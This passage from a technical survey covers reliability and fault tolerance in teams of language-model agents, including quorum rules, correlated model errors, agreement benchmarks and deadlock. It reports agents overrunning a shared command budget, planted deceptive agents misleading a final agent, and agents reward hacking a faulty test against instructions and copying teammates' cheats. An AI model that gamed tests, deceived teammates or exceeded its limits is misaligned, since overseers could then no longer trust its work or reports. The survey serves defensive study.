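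In the second failure, the agents together have all the facts, but their separate conclusions are inconsistent when combined. Suppose three agents match terms across three databases, and each handles one pair of databases. The first agent matches "author" in database 1 with "writer" in database 2. The second matches "writer" with "contributor" in database 3, and the third matches "contributor" with "editor" in database 1. Each match is defensible, but together they imply that "author" and "editor" mean the same thing, although database 1 treats them as different.

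Checking the agents' conclusions two at a time can miss this. Heng uses a theorem from database research to show that such checks are enough when the agents form a "join tree", meaning they can be arranged in a tree so that anything two agents share is also known to every agent on the path between them. A chain of planner, coder and tester normally qualifies, as does a team in which everyone deals only with a coordinator that holds all the shared information. Three agents do not qualify if each pair shares something different. For any arrangement that isn't a join tree, there are constraints that pass every pairwise check but cannot all be satisfied together.

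In 40 matching tasks built from public data, a single agent that saw all the databases left no contradictions. When separate agents each handled one pair of databases, contradictions remained in nine tasks, and pairwise checks caught none of them. A check of the whole network removed the contradictions in all nine tasks, but the repairs also deleted some correct matches.

The same failure can occur with a shared budget. If two agents share a budget of ten units and each spends six, neither exceeds ten, but together they spend twelve. Heng set a shared limit of 20 commands for a team of a planner, an executor and a verifier. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five runs when the agents could see the running total. It never exceeded the limit when the harness blocked the 21st command or when each agent had a fixed quota.

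The logic of shared budgets explains only part of this result. If three agents check the total before every command, bad timing can take them to 22 at most, but the median was 29 when the total was displayed. The agents must have largely ignored the number, which a better model might not do. Automatic checks can also fail. In an earlier version of the experiment, the harness limited the wrong quantity, and teams still issued between 22 and 67 commands. All these samples are small, and the budget experiments used a single model.

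### What more capable models can change

Gopinathan is right that greater intelligence does not remove these limits. Fischer and colleagues modelled each agent as a machine that has unlimited memory and possibly infinitely many internal states and can follow any deterministic rule, so their theorem already covers agents far more capable than any language model. The one-third limit for unsigned messages also holds however well the honest agents reason, because it depends on what they can observe. Capability does matter for signatures, which help only against agents that cannot forge them.

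The protocols that achieve these limits are harder to apply to language-model agents, because they require non-faulty agents to follow the rules exactly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) identifies three properties of these agents that break the usual assumptions: each output is a random sample, messages have no guaranteed format, and their meaning can drift over several rounds without an obvious error at any step. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8* (Meiklejohn, 2026) also warns that the two kinds of system do not correspond exactly, but considers the underlying coordination problems the same and recommends adapting the existing tools. The impossibility theorems still apply to an agent that miscounts votes, but a protocol that assumes correct counting no longer protects it. A more capable model,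 or a harness that does the counting, can restore that protection.

More capable models can also make failures rarer. They may misread fewer prompts, write clearer messages, notice conflicting designs sooner, and predict their teammates' choices better. The theorems do not limit these gains. They concern what a group can guarantee in the worst case, not how often that case occurs, so they are all compatible with a team that fails once in a million projects.

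Waiting a few months may therefore be reasonable for someone who wants a recipe app and can try again if the agents get stuck, but it doesn't help an operator who must guarantee that four agents will never leave a live server partly changed. The operator still has to decide how many agents may be faulty, what delays to expect and whether the agents sign their messages, and then use a protocol that works under those assumptions. A sufficiently capable agent might choose and install the protocol itself.

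## Proofs about agents that follow the rules but judge wrongly

A group can approve a harmful change even when the number of malicious agents is within the limit the group can tolerate. Suppose the four agents looking after the server need three approvals to act, and the proposed change to the maintenance account would let an intruder delete customer data. D is malicious and approves. A and B misread the request and approve too, while C objects. With three valid signatures, the change goes ahead. Only D broke the rules, and a group of four can tolerate one Byzantine agent, so every theorem about agreement still holds even though the decision is wrong.

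He and Yu's theory of epistemic faults deals with agents that follow the rules but judge wrongly. Such an agent may approve an action it should reject, or reject a good action or abstain from voting on it. The group may do harm if many agents wrongly approve the same action, but if their mistakes differ, it is more likely that no option will reach a quorum.

### Why counting votes cannot guarantee a correct decision

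He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee a correct decision. For example, four agents might rightly approve write access for a maintenance account that needs it. They might also approve it when it would expose customer data, because all four overlooked the risk. The rule receives the same four signed approvals in both cases, so it must give the same answer. It must either accept the harmful change in the second case or reject even unanimous approval, which means it would never approve anything.

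The argument covers every rule of this kind, including rules that require unanimity, give some agents more weight or add further rounds of voting. Unlike Heng's proof, which is about teams that lack a fact they need, it is about agents that may have all the facts and still misjudge them.

The proof rules out only a guarantee, so four approvals may still be good evidence that a change is safe. To get a guarantee, He and Yu conclude, a group needs something besides the votes, such as a mechanical check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence that the action is right, or a limit on how many rule-following agents will approve the same wrong action. For the server, a program might apply the change to a test copy and confirm that the account still can't reach customer data, though this would settle only that one point.

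Adding more copies of the same model does not provide the missing guarantee. Suppose enough agents to form a quorum run one model, and every copy wrongly approves the same 2% of harmful requests. The group then approves at least that 2%, no matter how many copies the operator adds, unless the operator also raises the quorum.

### Choosing a quorum when some agents are mistaken

With a limit on shared mistakes, the operator can work out which quorums are safe. He and Yu use two numbers in addition to n and f:

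- e is the largest number of rule-following agents that will approve the same wrong action.
- u is the largest number of rule-following agents whose support for a good action will be unusable, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or answer in an incompatible form.

Incompatible answers are a problem for language models. In one of He and Yu's examples, two models propose the same permission for a storage folder but list its fields in a different order. Software that compares the raw text counts these as two proposals, which splits the vote.

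The quorum q has to meet three conditions.

1. **q > f + e.** A harmful action can collect votes from all f malicious agents and from e mistaken ones, so the quorum must be larger than both groups together.
2. **2q − n > f.** This is the usual condition that any two quorums share a non-faulty agent. Mistaken agents don't affect it, because each of them still signs only one option.
3. **q ≤ n − f − u.** A good action must be able to reach the quorum even if the malicious agents stay silent and u others give no usable support.

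| n | f | e | u | Smallest q for condition 1 | Smallest q for condition 2 | Largest q for condition 3 | Quorums that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6, 7 or 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | none |

The last row is the case of A, B and D. Requiring all four approvals would have stopped the harmful change, but D could then block every good change by staying silent.

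If no agent is ever mistaken, e and u are zero and the conditions reduce to the familiar n > 3f. An operator could also count mistaken agents as Byzantine and use the older theorems unchanged, but this would require more agents. With f = 1, e = 3 and u = 1, the older theorems require 13 agents, while He and Yu's conditions require only seven, with a quorum of five. Their conditions require fewer because mistaken agents do not equivocate.

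Conditions 1 and 3 can both hold only if n > 2f + e + u. No quorum works in the second row of the table. Adding an eleventh agent that judged correctly would make a quorum of eight work, but adding one that shared the others' mistake would not help, because it would increase both n and e by one.

### Where independence matters

The theorems about Byzantine agents hold even if the f faulty agents run the same model, belong to the same owner and follow a common plan. People often say that the theorems assume agents fail independently, and He and Yu (2026) wrote in *Semantic Quorum Assurance* that classical Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". Their paper on epistemic faults, published a month later, correctly states that it does not.

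Estimates of f or e depend on whether agents err independently. If each of seven agents misjudges 10% of requests, three or more misjudge the same request about 2.6% of the time when their errors are independent, and 10% of the time when they always err together.

Shared errors are also harder to detect. With independent errors, at least one of the seven agents is wrong on about 52% of requests, and disagreement usually reveals this. When the agents always err together, the operator sees a unanimous vote every time, even when all the agents are wrong.

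### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter runs all the versions and outputs the majority result. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the least reliable was right on 99% of the tests.

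If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame either mistake on the instructions, and students at both universities made errors that coincided.

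Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The original paper warned only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and explicitly did not say that the method fails.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote a program in each of three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

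Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently, the group average would have been below one. About two thirds of the groups never failed, but the other 5,452 failed about 416 times each, slightly more than an average program on its own. Voting did not help groups in which two members had the same serious bug.

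A larger study of simpler programs found a smaller benefit. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Taking a majority of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all five programs came from one model. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompts.

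### Language models that make the same mistakes

Agents that vote on a request usually judge it rather than write a program, so studies of models' answers are closer to the case He and Yu describe. These studies measure whether models fail on the same questions, and some also measure whether they choose the same wrong answer. In a vote to approve or reject, there is only one wrong answer, so models that fail on the same question also choose the same wrong answer.

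When agents choose among several plans, mistakes are dangerous only if they coincide, which they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, in a test of legal knowledge. In that test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting could not identify which model that was.

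Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With k = 9 and φ = 0.39, this is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models with the same average correlation would be worth only about 2.6.

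All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and he deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. The best single model matched or beat the panel, but this comparison favours the single model because an operator doesn't know beforehand which one will do best.

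Models also make shared errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions about future events. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprise makes all good forecasters wrong in the same direction. But the paper reports that the correlation is usually only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

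Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than operators expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to explain why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

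Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 9.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Replacing one of them with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26 and the shared error rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 25% of false claims, the shared error rate is 9.5%, and most of the benefit disappears.

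Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models with publicly available weights. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

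Correlations between pairs of models cannot show how often a whole group fails. Suppose three agents face four equally common kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Wrong agents in group 1 | Wrong agents in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | none |
| 2 | A only | A and B |
| 3 | B only | A and C |
| 4 | C only | B and C |

In both groups, each agent is wrong on half of the requests and any two agents are wrong together on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three agents are wrong together on a quarter of requests in group 1 and on none in group 2.

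*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result for three or more models and measures the gap with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The problems were also open-ended, so the models may have given different wrong answers. A group that needed a quorum for one answer might then have reached no decision rather than a wrong one.

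Better models may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when they erred, even if they came from different companies. More accurate models also make fewer errors, so the number of shared errors may still fall. An operator could therefore see e close to zero on most requests but close to n on a few difficult ones.

### A panel of different models and roles

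He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance is a voting system designed to account for shared errors. An agent proposing a change to a live system must describe the exact change, list the conditions that should still hold afterwards, and attach its evidence. The voting system then picks a panel of two to seven agents, depending on how much damage the change could do. The panel mixes different models and roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and avoids combining agents whose past errors were strongly correlated. Panel members have read-only access. They sign their votes, which the voting system weights by confidence, and certain roles can veto the change. A separate program makes the change only after checking that the right panel approved this exact request.

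He and Yu evaluated the design using 500 invented scenarios involving cloud servers, databases and access permissions. They tuned the system on 100 of these and tested it on the other 400.

| Method | Harmful changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of agents running one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
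| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Using different models explains only part of the large gap between the two panels. The single-model panel used a small, fast model, while the full system also had access to two much stronger ones. Removing the requirement for diverse models and roles raised approvals of harmful changes from 0.3% to 6.9%, and giving the agents generic roles raised them to 14.8%. Telling each agent what to look for therefore seems to matter a great deal.

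The test scenarios also came from the same templates as the tuning scenarios. In a later paper, He and Yu call this kind of split insufficient and recommend testing on new families of tasks. In a simulation that made the panel's errors fully correlated, the system approved 8.4% of harmful changes.

He and Yu claim a guarantee only for the final program. If it works correctly and its keys are secure, no change can happen without the required votes. They explicitly do not claim that every approved change is safe.

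### Measuring shared mistakes

The three quorum conditions are only as reliable as the values of e and u, which nobody can derive from the protocol. He and Yu propose measuring them by giving a panel requests with known right answers. The operator counts how many agents approve each harmful request, then sets e high enough that the count exceeds it only with some small accepted probability, such as 5%. The operator sets u in the same way, by counting unusable votes on good requests. He and Yu illustrate the method with made-up figures for a panel of seven, but report no measured values for any real panel.

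Kohli's results suggest that the measured values could be discouraging. All nine of his models were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If they had all made the same mistake on those items, an operator willing to accept a 5% risk would have to set e at nine, and no quorum would work.

Measuring rare failures requires very large tests. If a panel approves none of 500 harmful requests, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true approval rate for such requests is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million harmful requests with no approvals. The operator also needs the right answer for each request, perhaps from a simulation or an expert audit. This may be practical for a sample of requests even when it would be too slow or expensive for every decision.

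Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the error stays hidden. The method therefore gives a lower bound on how common shared errors are, whereas a safe quorum depends on knowing an upper bound.

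The measurements apply only to the panel and the kind of task tested. A panel that rarely misjudges routine permission changes may do much worse on partly completed data migrations. New models, prompts, tools or reference documents can also change e and u, and a company may update a model without telling its users. He and Yu suggest repeating the measurements at least every 30 days and after any known change. Letting agents read one another's reasoning before they vote could increase e, since mistakes and even cheating can spread between agents.

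Deliberate attacks are harder to allow for. Suppose only one harmful request in 1,000 fools enough agents to pass. This may be an acceptable risk if requests arrive by chance, but an attacker can test thousands of versions on copies of the same models and submit only one that works. The average error rate is then a poor measure of the danger. To cover such attacks, He and Yu say that e must hold for every request the attacker could submit, or that f must include the agents the attacker can influence. Either number can be large if all the agents read the same evidence. A false entry in the server's log could mislead A, B and C together, even if each runs a different company's model.

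## Experiments on whether language-model agents agree and contain faults

The theorems about agreement assume that every non-faulty agent follows a protocol, but many teams of language-model agents have none. Their operators describe the goal in a prompt and leave the agents to work out how to agree. Berdoz and colleagues tested how well this works with a game in which the agents only need to settle on the same number and have no reason to prefer one number to another.

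### The number game

Each agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, it reads a summary of the other agents' latest proposals and reasons, proposes a number with a short public explanation, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid if all non-faulty agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

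The first groups had 4, 8 or 16 members, none of them faulty. Every member of a group ran the same model, either Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-14B.

| Runs without faulty agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of sixteen | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, no warning about traitors | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warning that there may be traitors | 59.1% |

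Most failures were timeouts. The paper reports 600 of these runs, although 25 runs for each of the 12 combinations of model, group size and prompt would total 300. Results for a single combination are imprecise, since 15 successes in 25 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 41% to 77%.

Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight non-faulty copies of the larger model with one to four faulty agents instructed to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one faulty agent made valid agreement much rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom stopped with an invalid result.

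The stopping rule may explain part of this. With three or four faulty agents, a two-thirds majority takes at least eight votes. If the faulty agents vote to continue, all eight non-faulty agents have to vote to stop, and a single one that doesn't can keep the game going until the deadline. The faulty agents also had no number to promote, because they won whenever the others disagreed or ran out of time. The rarity of wrong values is therefore weak evidence about how an attacker who wants a specific result would fare.

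### What the game measures

When no agent is faulty, a simple rule solves the game. All the agents announce their starting numbers, and everyone adopts the lowest. Since they all see the same messages, they hold the same valid number after one exchange. The low scores therefore measure how well the agents coordinate without being given a procedure, and are not evidence that groups of language models cannot agree.

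The prompt did advise agents to look at what most of them were proposing. But four random numbers between 0 and 50 are all different about 89% of the time, so a small group usually starts with no majority to follow. Each agent then has to guess which number the others will move to while they are making the same guess.

No rule can guarantee a valid result in groups of this size when there is a hidden faulty agent. If nine agents announce nine different numbers, only one agent proposed whichever number the group picks, and that agent may be the faulty one. More discussion doesn't help, because the faulty agent can behave exactly like an honest agent that started with its number. A guarantee is possible only if the group is so large that some number must be shared by more agents than could be faulty. With 51 possible numbers and one faulty agent, that takes 52 agents. With two options, such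 as approving and rejecting, the usual minimum of four agents is enough.

The effect of warning agents about traitors is also less clear than the 16-point gap suggests, because the comparison prompt assured the agents that everyone was honest and told them to trust one another. The gap therefore measures the difference between a warning and a reassurance, and results with a neutral prompt might fall anywhere between the two.

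El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, found a related effect in larger models. Four agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. An agent that chooses the hare always gets 3 points. One that chooses the stag gets 10 if all the others do too, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, each agent broadcasts one word. In one version, each agent saw the words of only two of the other three. All four agents chose the stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt explained this restriction, and in every round when the software imposed it without the prompt mentioning it. The second prompt also left out the number of players, so the agents may not have realised that anyone was missing.

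A simple procedure can help agents agree more than careful wording does. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, 15 non-faulty copies of the small model Llama 3.2 3B played a similar game, in which any shared number counted as success. In one test, the software removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw the rest. Agreement rose from 30% to 100% with two faulty agents and from 60% to 100% with none, in ten runs each. The improvement without faulty agents suggests that the filter helps mainly by leaving only a few middle values to choose from. The faulty agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, so an attacker that proposed moderate numbers could evade it.

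### Stronger models and larger groups

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are small models from 2025. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested ten other models, some much stronger, on a simpler agreement task. Groups of 4 to 16 agents had to all choose the same option, 0 or 1. Each agent could exchange messages only with its neighbours in a network, for enough rounds that information from any agent could reach every other. No agent was faulty.

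Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved this task every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini 99% of the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku 69%, and Llama 4 Scout 67%. All the models were tested on the same networks, so this is fairly good evidence that better models agree more reliably when no procedure is prescribed. But the task had no validity condition, so copies of one model that all happened to favour 1 would have succeeded without reading any messages.

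When agents elect a leader, exactly one must claim the role, so that shortcut doesn't work. Gemini 2.5 Flash still succeeded every time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Haiku fell to 19%. Other tasks remained difficult. In one, agents had to split into a fixed number of teams with no two neighbours on the same team, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of cases.

Grötschla and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks of 20 to 100 agents. The success rate fell steadily as the networks grew and was close to zero on every task at 100 agents. Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counts a run as a failure if any agent gives a wrong final answer. If each agent independently gave the right answer 97% of the time, a group of four would succeed in 89% of runs and a group of 100 in only 5%. A real deployment might not need every agent to be right.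 If it required a quorum of only 67 out of 100, for example, it could tolerate up to 33 mistaken agents.

The transcripts also suggest other causes. Some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. In others, agents assumed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept whatever their neighbours told them, which usually helped but sometimes spread false information about the network. Current models would probably do better than those tested, but a written protocol would remove the first two problems for any model that can follow it.

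### Deadlock and rounds of discussion

Identical agents have another problem when success requires them to act differently. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied it using the dining philosophers, a classic puzzle about programs that share resources. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, no forks remain and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock. Coding agents could deadlock in the same way if each locked one file while waiting for a file that another agent had locked.

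When all the agents acted at the same time without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70%, Llama 4 Maverick in 77% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Random choices make it unlikely that they will all do the same thing at once.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst.

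| Set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs with deadlock |
|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Rule about which fork to pick up first | 0% |
| Instruction to wait at random before picking up a fork | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% |
| Ten agents, no messages | 10% |

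Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, so the zeros are compatible with true rates of up to about 16%.

One round of messages probably fails because the agents all announce their plans at once. If the plans clash, each agent can change its own but doesn't know which others will change theirs. With more rounds, they can settle who goes first. But even after three rounds, the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

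The rule about forks worked better than three rounds of messages. Even-numbered agents reached first for the fork on their right and odd-numbered agents for the one on their left, so they could not all take the same side. The agents ate 0.73 meals per time step with the rule and 0.56 with the messages. The rule needed no extra calls to the model, while the messages required four to five times as many calls.

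More rounds of discussion do not always lead to agreement. Agents in the number game often failed to agree even with 50 rounds available. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, groups with six or nine faulty agents almost never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Larger groups do not always do worse. Deadlock became rarer with ten philosophers because it requires every fork to be held at once.

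The benchmark also defines deadlock broadly. It counts a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, although an agent could still put its fork down in the next step. It also counts runs in which some agents had not finished their meals after 30 steps. By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of runs even when the agents took turns, but its agents spent over a third of their actions waiting and often ran out of time.

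### One deceptive member

Many teams combine their members' work without a vote. In the Mixture of Agents design, three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final agent produces the team's answer. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, made one of the first six agents deceptive. The team's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general question answering, fell from 49.2% to 37.9%, which cancelled the benefit of using a team.

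The damage was greater in a reading test, where the final agent had to answer difficult multiple-choice questions about a long story it could not see, relying on arguments from the other agents. In one version, those agents each had only part of the story. The final agent got 37.9% of the answers right without help and 92.8% with honest teammates. Its accuracy fell to 44.3% when one agent in the second group of three was deceptive, arguing against the correct answer and for a wrong one.

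This was the most severe case that Wolf and colleagues found, but it shows that a theorem about numbers of agents does little to protect a team with the wrong structure. One faulty agent in seven is well within the one-third limit, but that limit assumes a protocol in which honest agents can outvote a liar. Here, one agent judged which argument was most persuasive. In the standard version of the test, the honest agents knew the correct answer. If the three agents in the second group had voted, the two honest agents would have outvoted the dishonest one every time.

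Three deceptive agents did more harm in the first group than in the second, because the deceptive agents in the second group read truthful answers first and then argued less effectively for false ones. When they were told to ignore what they read, they did more harm in the second group. Larger final agents were harder to deceive, but a model with 405 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 70 billion.

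Agents that recognise a liar may still be unable to stop it from doing harm. In the stag game, El Mir and colleagues had one agent always announce "stag" and then choose the hare. The other agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second, and their written reasoning showed that they had noticed the betrayal. They could not restore cooperation because the game requires all four agents to choose the stag and offers no way to exclude one. The sensible response was to switch to the hare. Models that usually did so earned 2.42 points per round, while those that kept trying to cooperate earned 0.45.

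### Cheating that spreads between agents

Each of these experiments fixes the number of faulty agents in advance. A protocol needs only an upper limit, f, on this number, but an operator who tests agents one at a time may set the limit far too low if agents learn bad behaviour from one another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

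Agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A group of 16 agents can tolerate five Byzantine members. If each agent broke the rules independently 7% of the time, more than five would do so in only about one group in 2,000. But once the shared record contains an accepted cheat, nearly the whole group may break the rules. The theorems still hold, but an operator who assumed independent faults has estimated f too low.

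Rejecting a cheat does not fully stop it from spreading. When an AI reviewer examined the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The record probably spreads cheating by making it seem permitted and by showing how to do it. A "rejected" label removes the apparent permission but leaves the working code visible. Even an agent working alone was more likely to cheat when its instructions said that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 agents given that instruction cheated.

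Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent had instructions to cheat, 64 always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. The code carried no labels. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, which is about 58 cheaters per network, including the original one. A protocol for 256 agents can tolerate 85 cheaters, so the networks were still within the limit, but the number had risen in every round. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

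Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because only the one planted cheater was assigned at random. Some problems may have made every agent in a network more likely to cheat, regardless of its neighbours.

An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). Restarting agents regularly may therefore limit the spread of cheating, much as Castro and Liskov restored replicas at intervals to remove hidden attackers. Restarting would not help if the new agents read the same record.

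Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one with an "accepted" label. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other models from the same company may behave differently, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

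All of the experiments involved programming, and most used one model and started from a planted cheat. None of the agents ran an agreement protocol, and an agent that games a test might still report its votes honestly. The result that applies to agreement protocols is that the number of rule-breakers can depend on what the agents have seen, so testing agents individually cannot establish that number.

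### Lost messages and ignored evidence

Faults also spread when every agent is honest but communication between them fails. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, including web administration, office work and software repair, and in most runs deliberately delayed, removed or altered a message.

One experiment compared three ways of organising a team of language-model agents. In a sequential team, a planner instructs a worker, which passes its evidence to a verifier, which reports to a final decision-maker. In a hierarchical team, one supervisor gives the worker its task and judges the evidence. A "flat" team is a sequential team in which the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision-maker. When messages were faulty, flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks, sequential teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams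 3.2%.

The size of this gap depends on where the faults occurred. In the main experiment, five of the six types of fault affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, which is the step that the extra link duplicates. When the evidence was lost at that step, the success rate of flat teams was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other teams. When a fault affected an earlier message, such as the request to the worker, the difference was less than one point. The results support having a second route for important information, but they do not show that teams without a supervisor are generally more reliable.

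Lamport and colleagues' proofs also require a route that avoids the faulty agent, and a better model is no substitute for that route. Switching models fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat design fixed 19% to 27%.

When part of a message was missing but the rest was still readable, 76% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign of trouble. The extra link hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 16.6% of runs with flat teams and 17.6% with sequential ones. Collecting the evidence again helped if the new copy arrived undamaged, but resending the damaged evidence did not. All these faults were accidental communication errors, whereas a malicious worker could send the same false evidence along both routes.

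The connections between agents may matter less for what a group comes to believe. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that in groups of small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, the pattern of connections had little effect on the group's final conclusion. Some models confidently agreed on false claims. A second route between agents can deliver evidence that would otherwise be lost, but the agents still have to judge it correctly.

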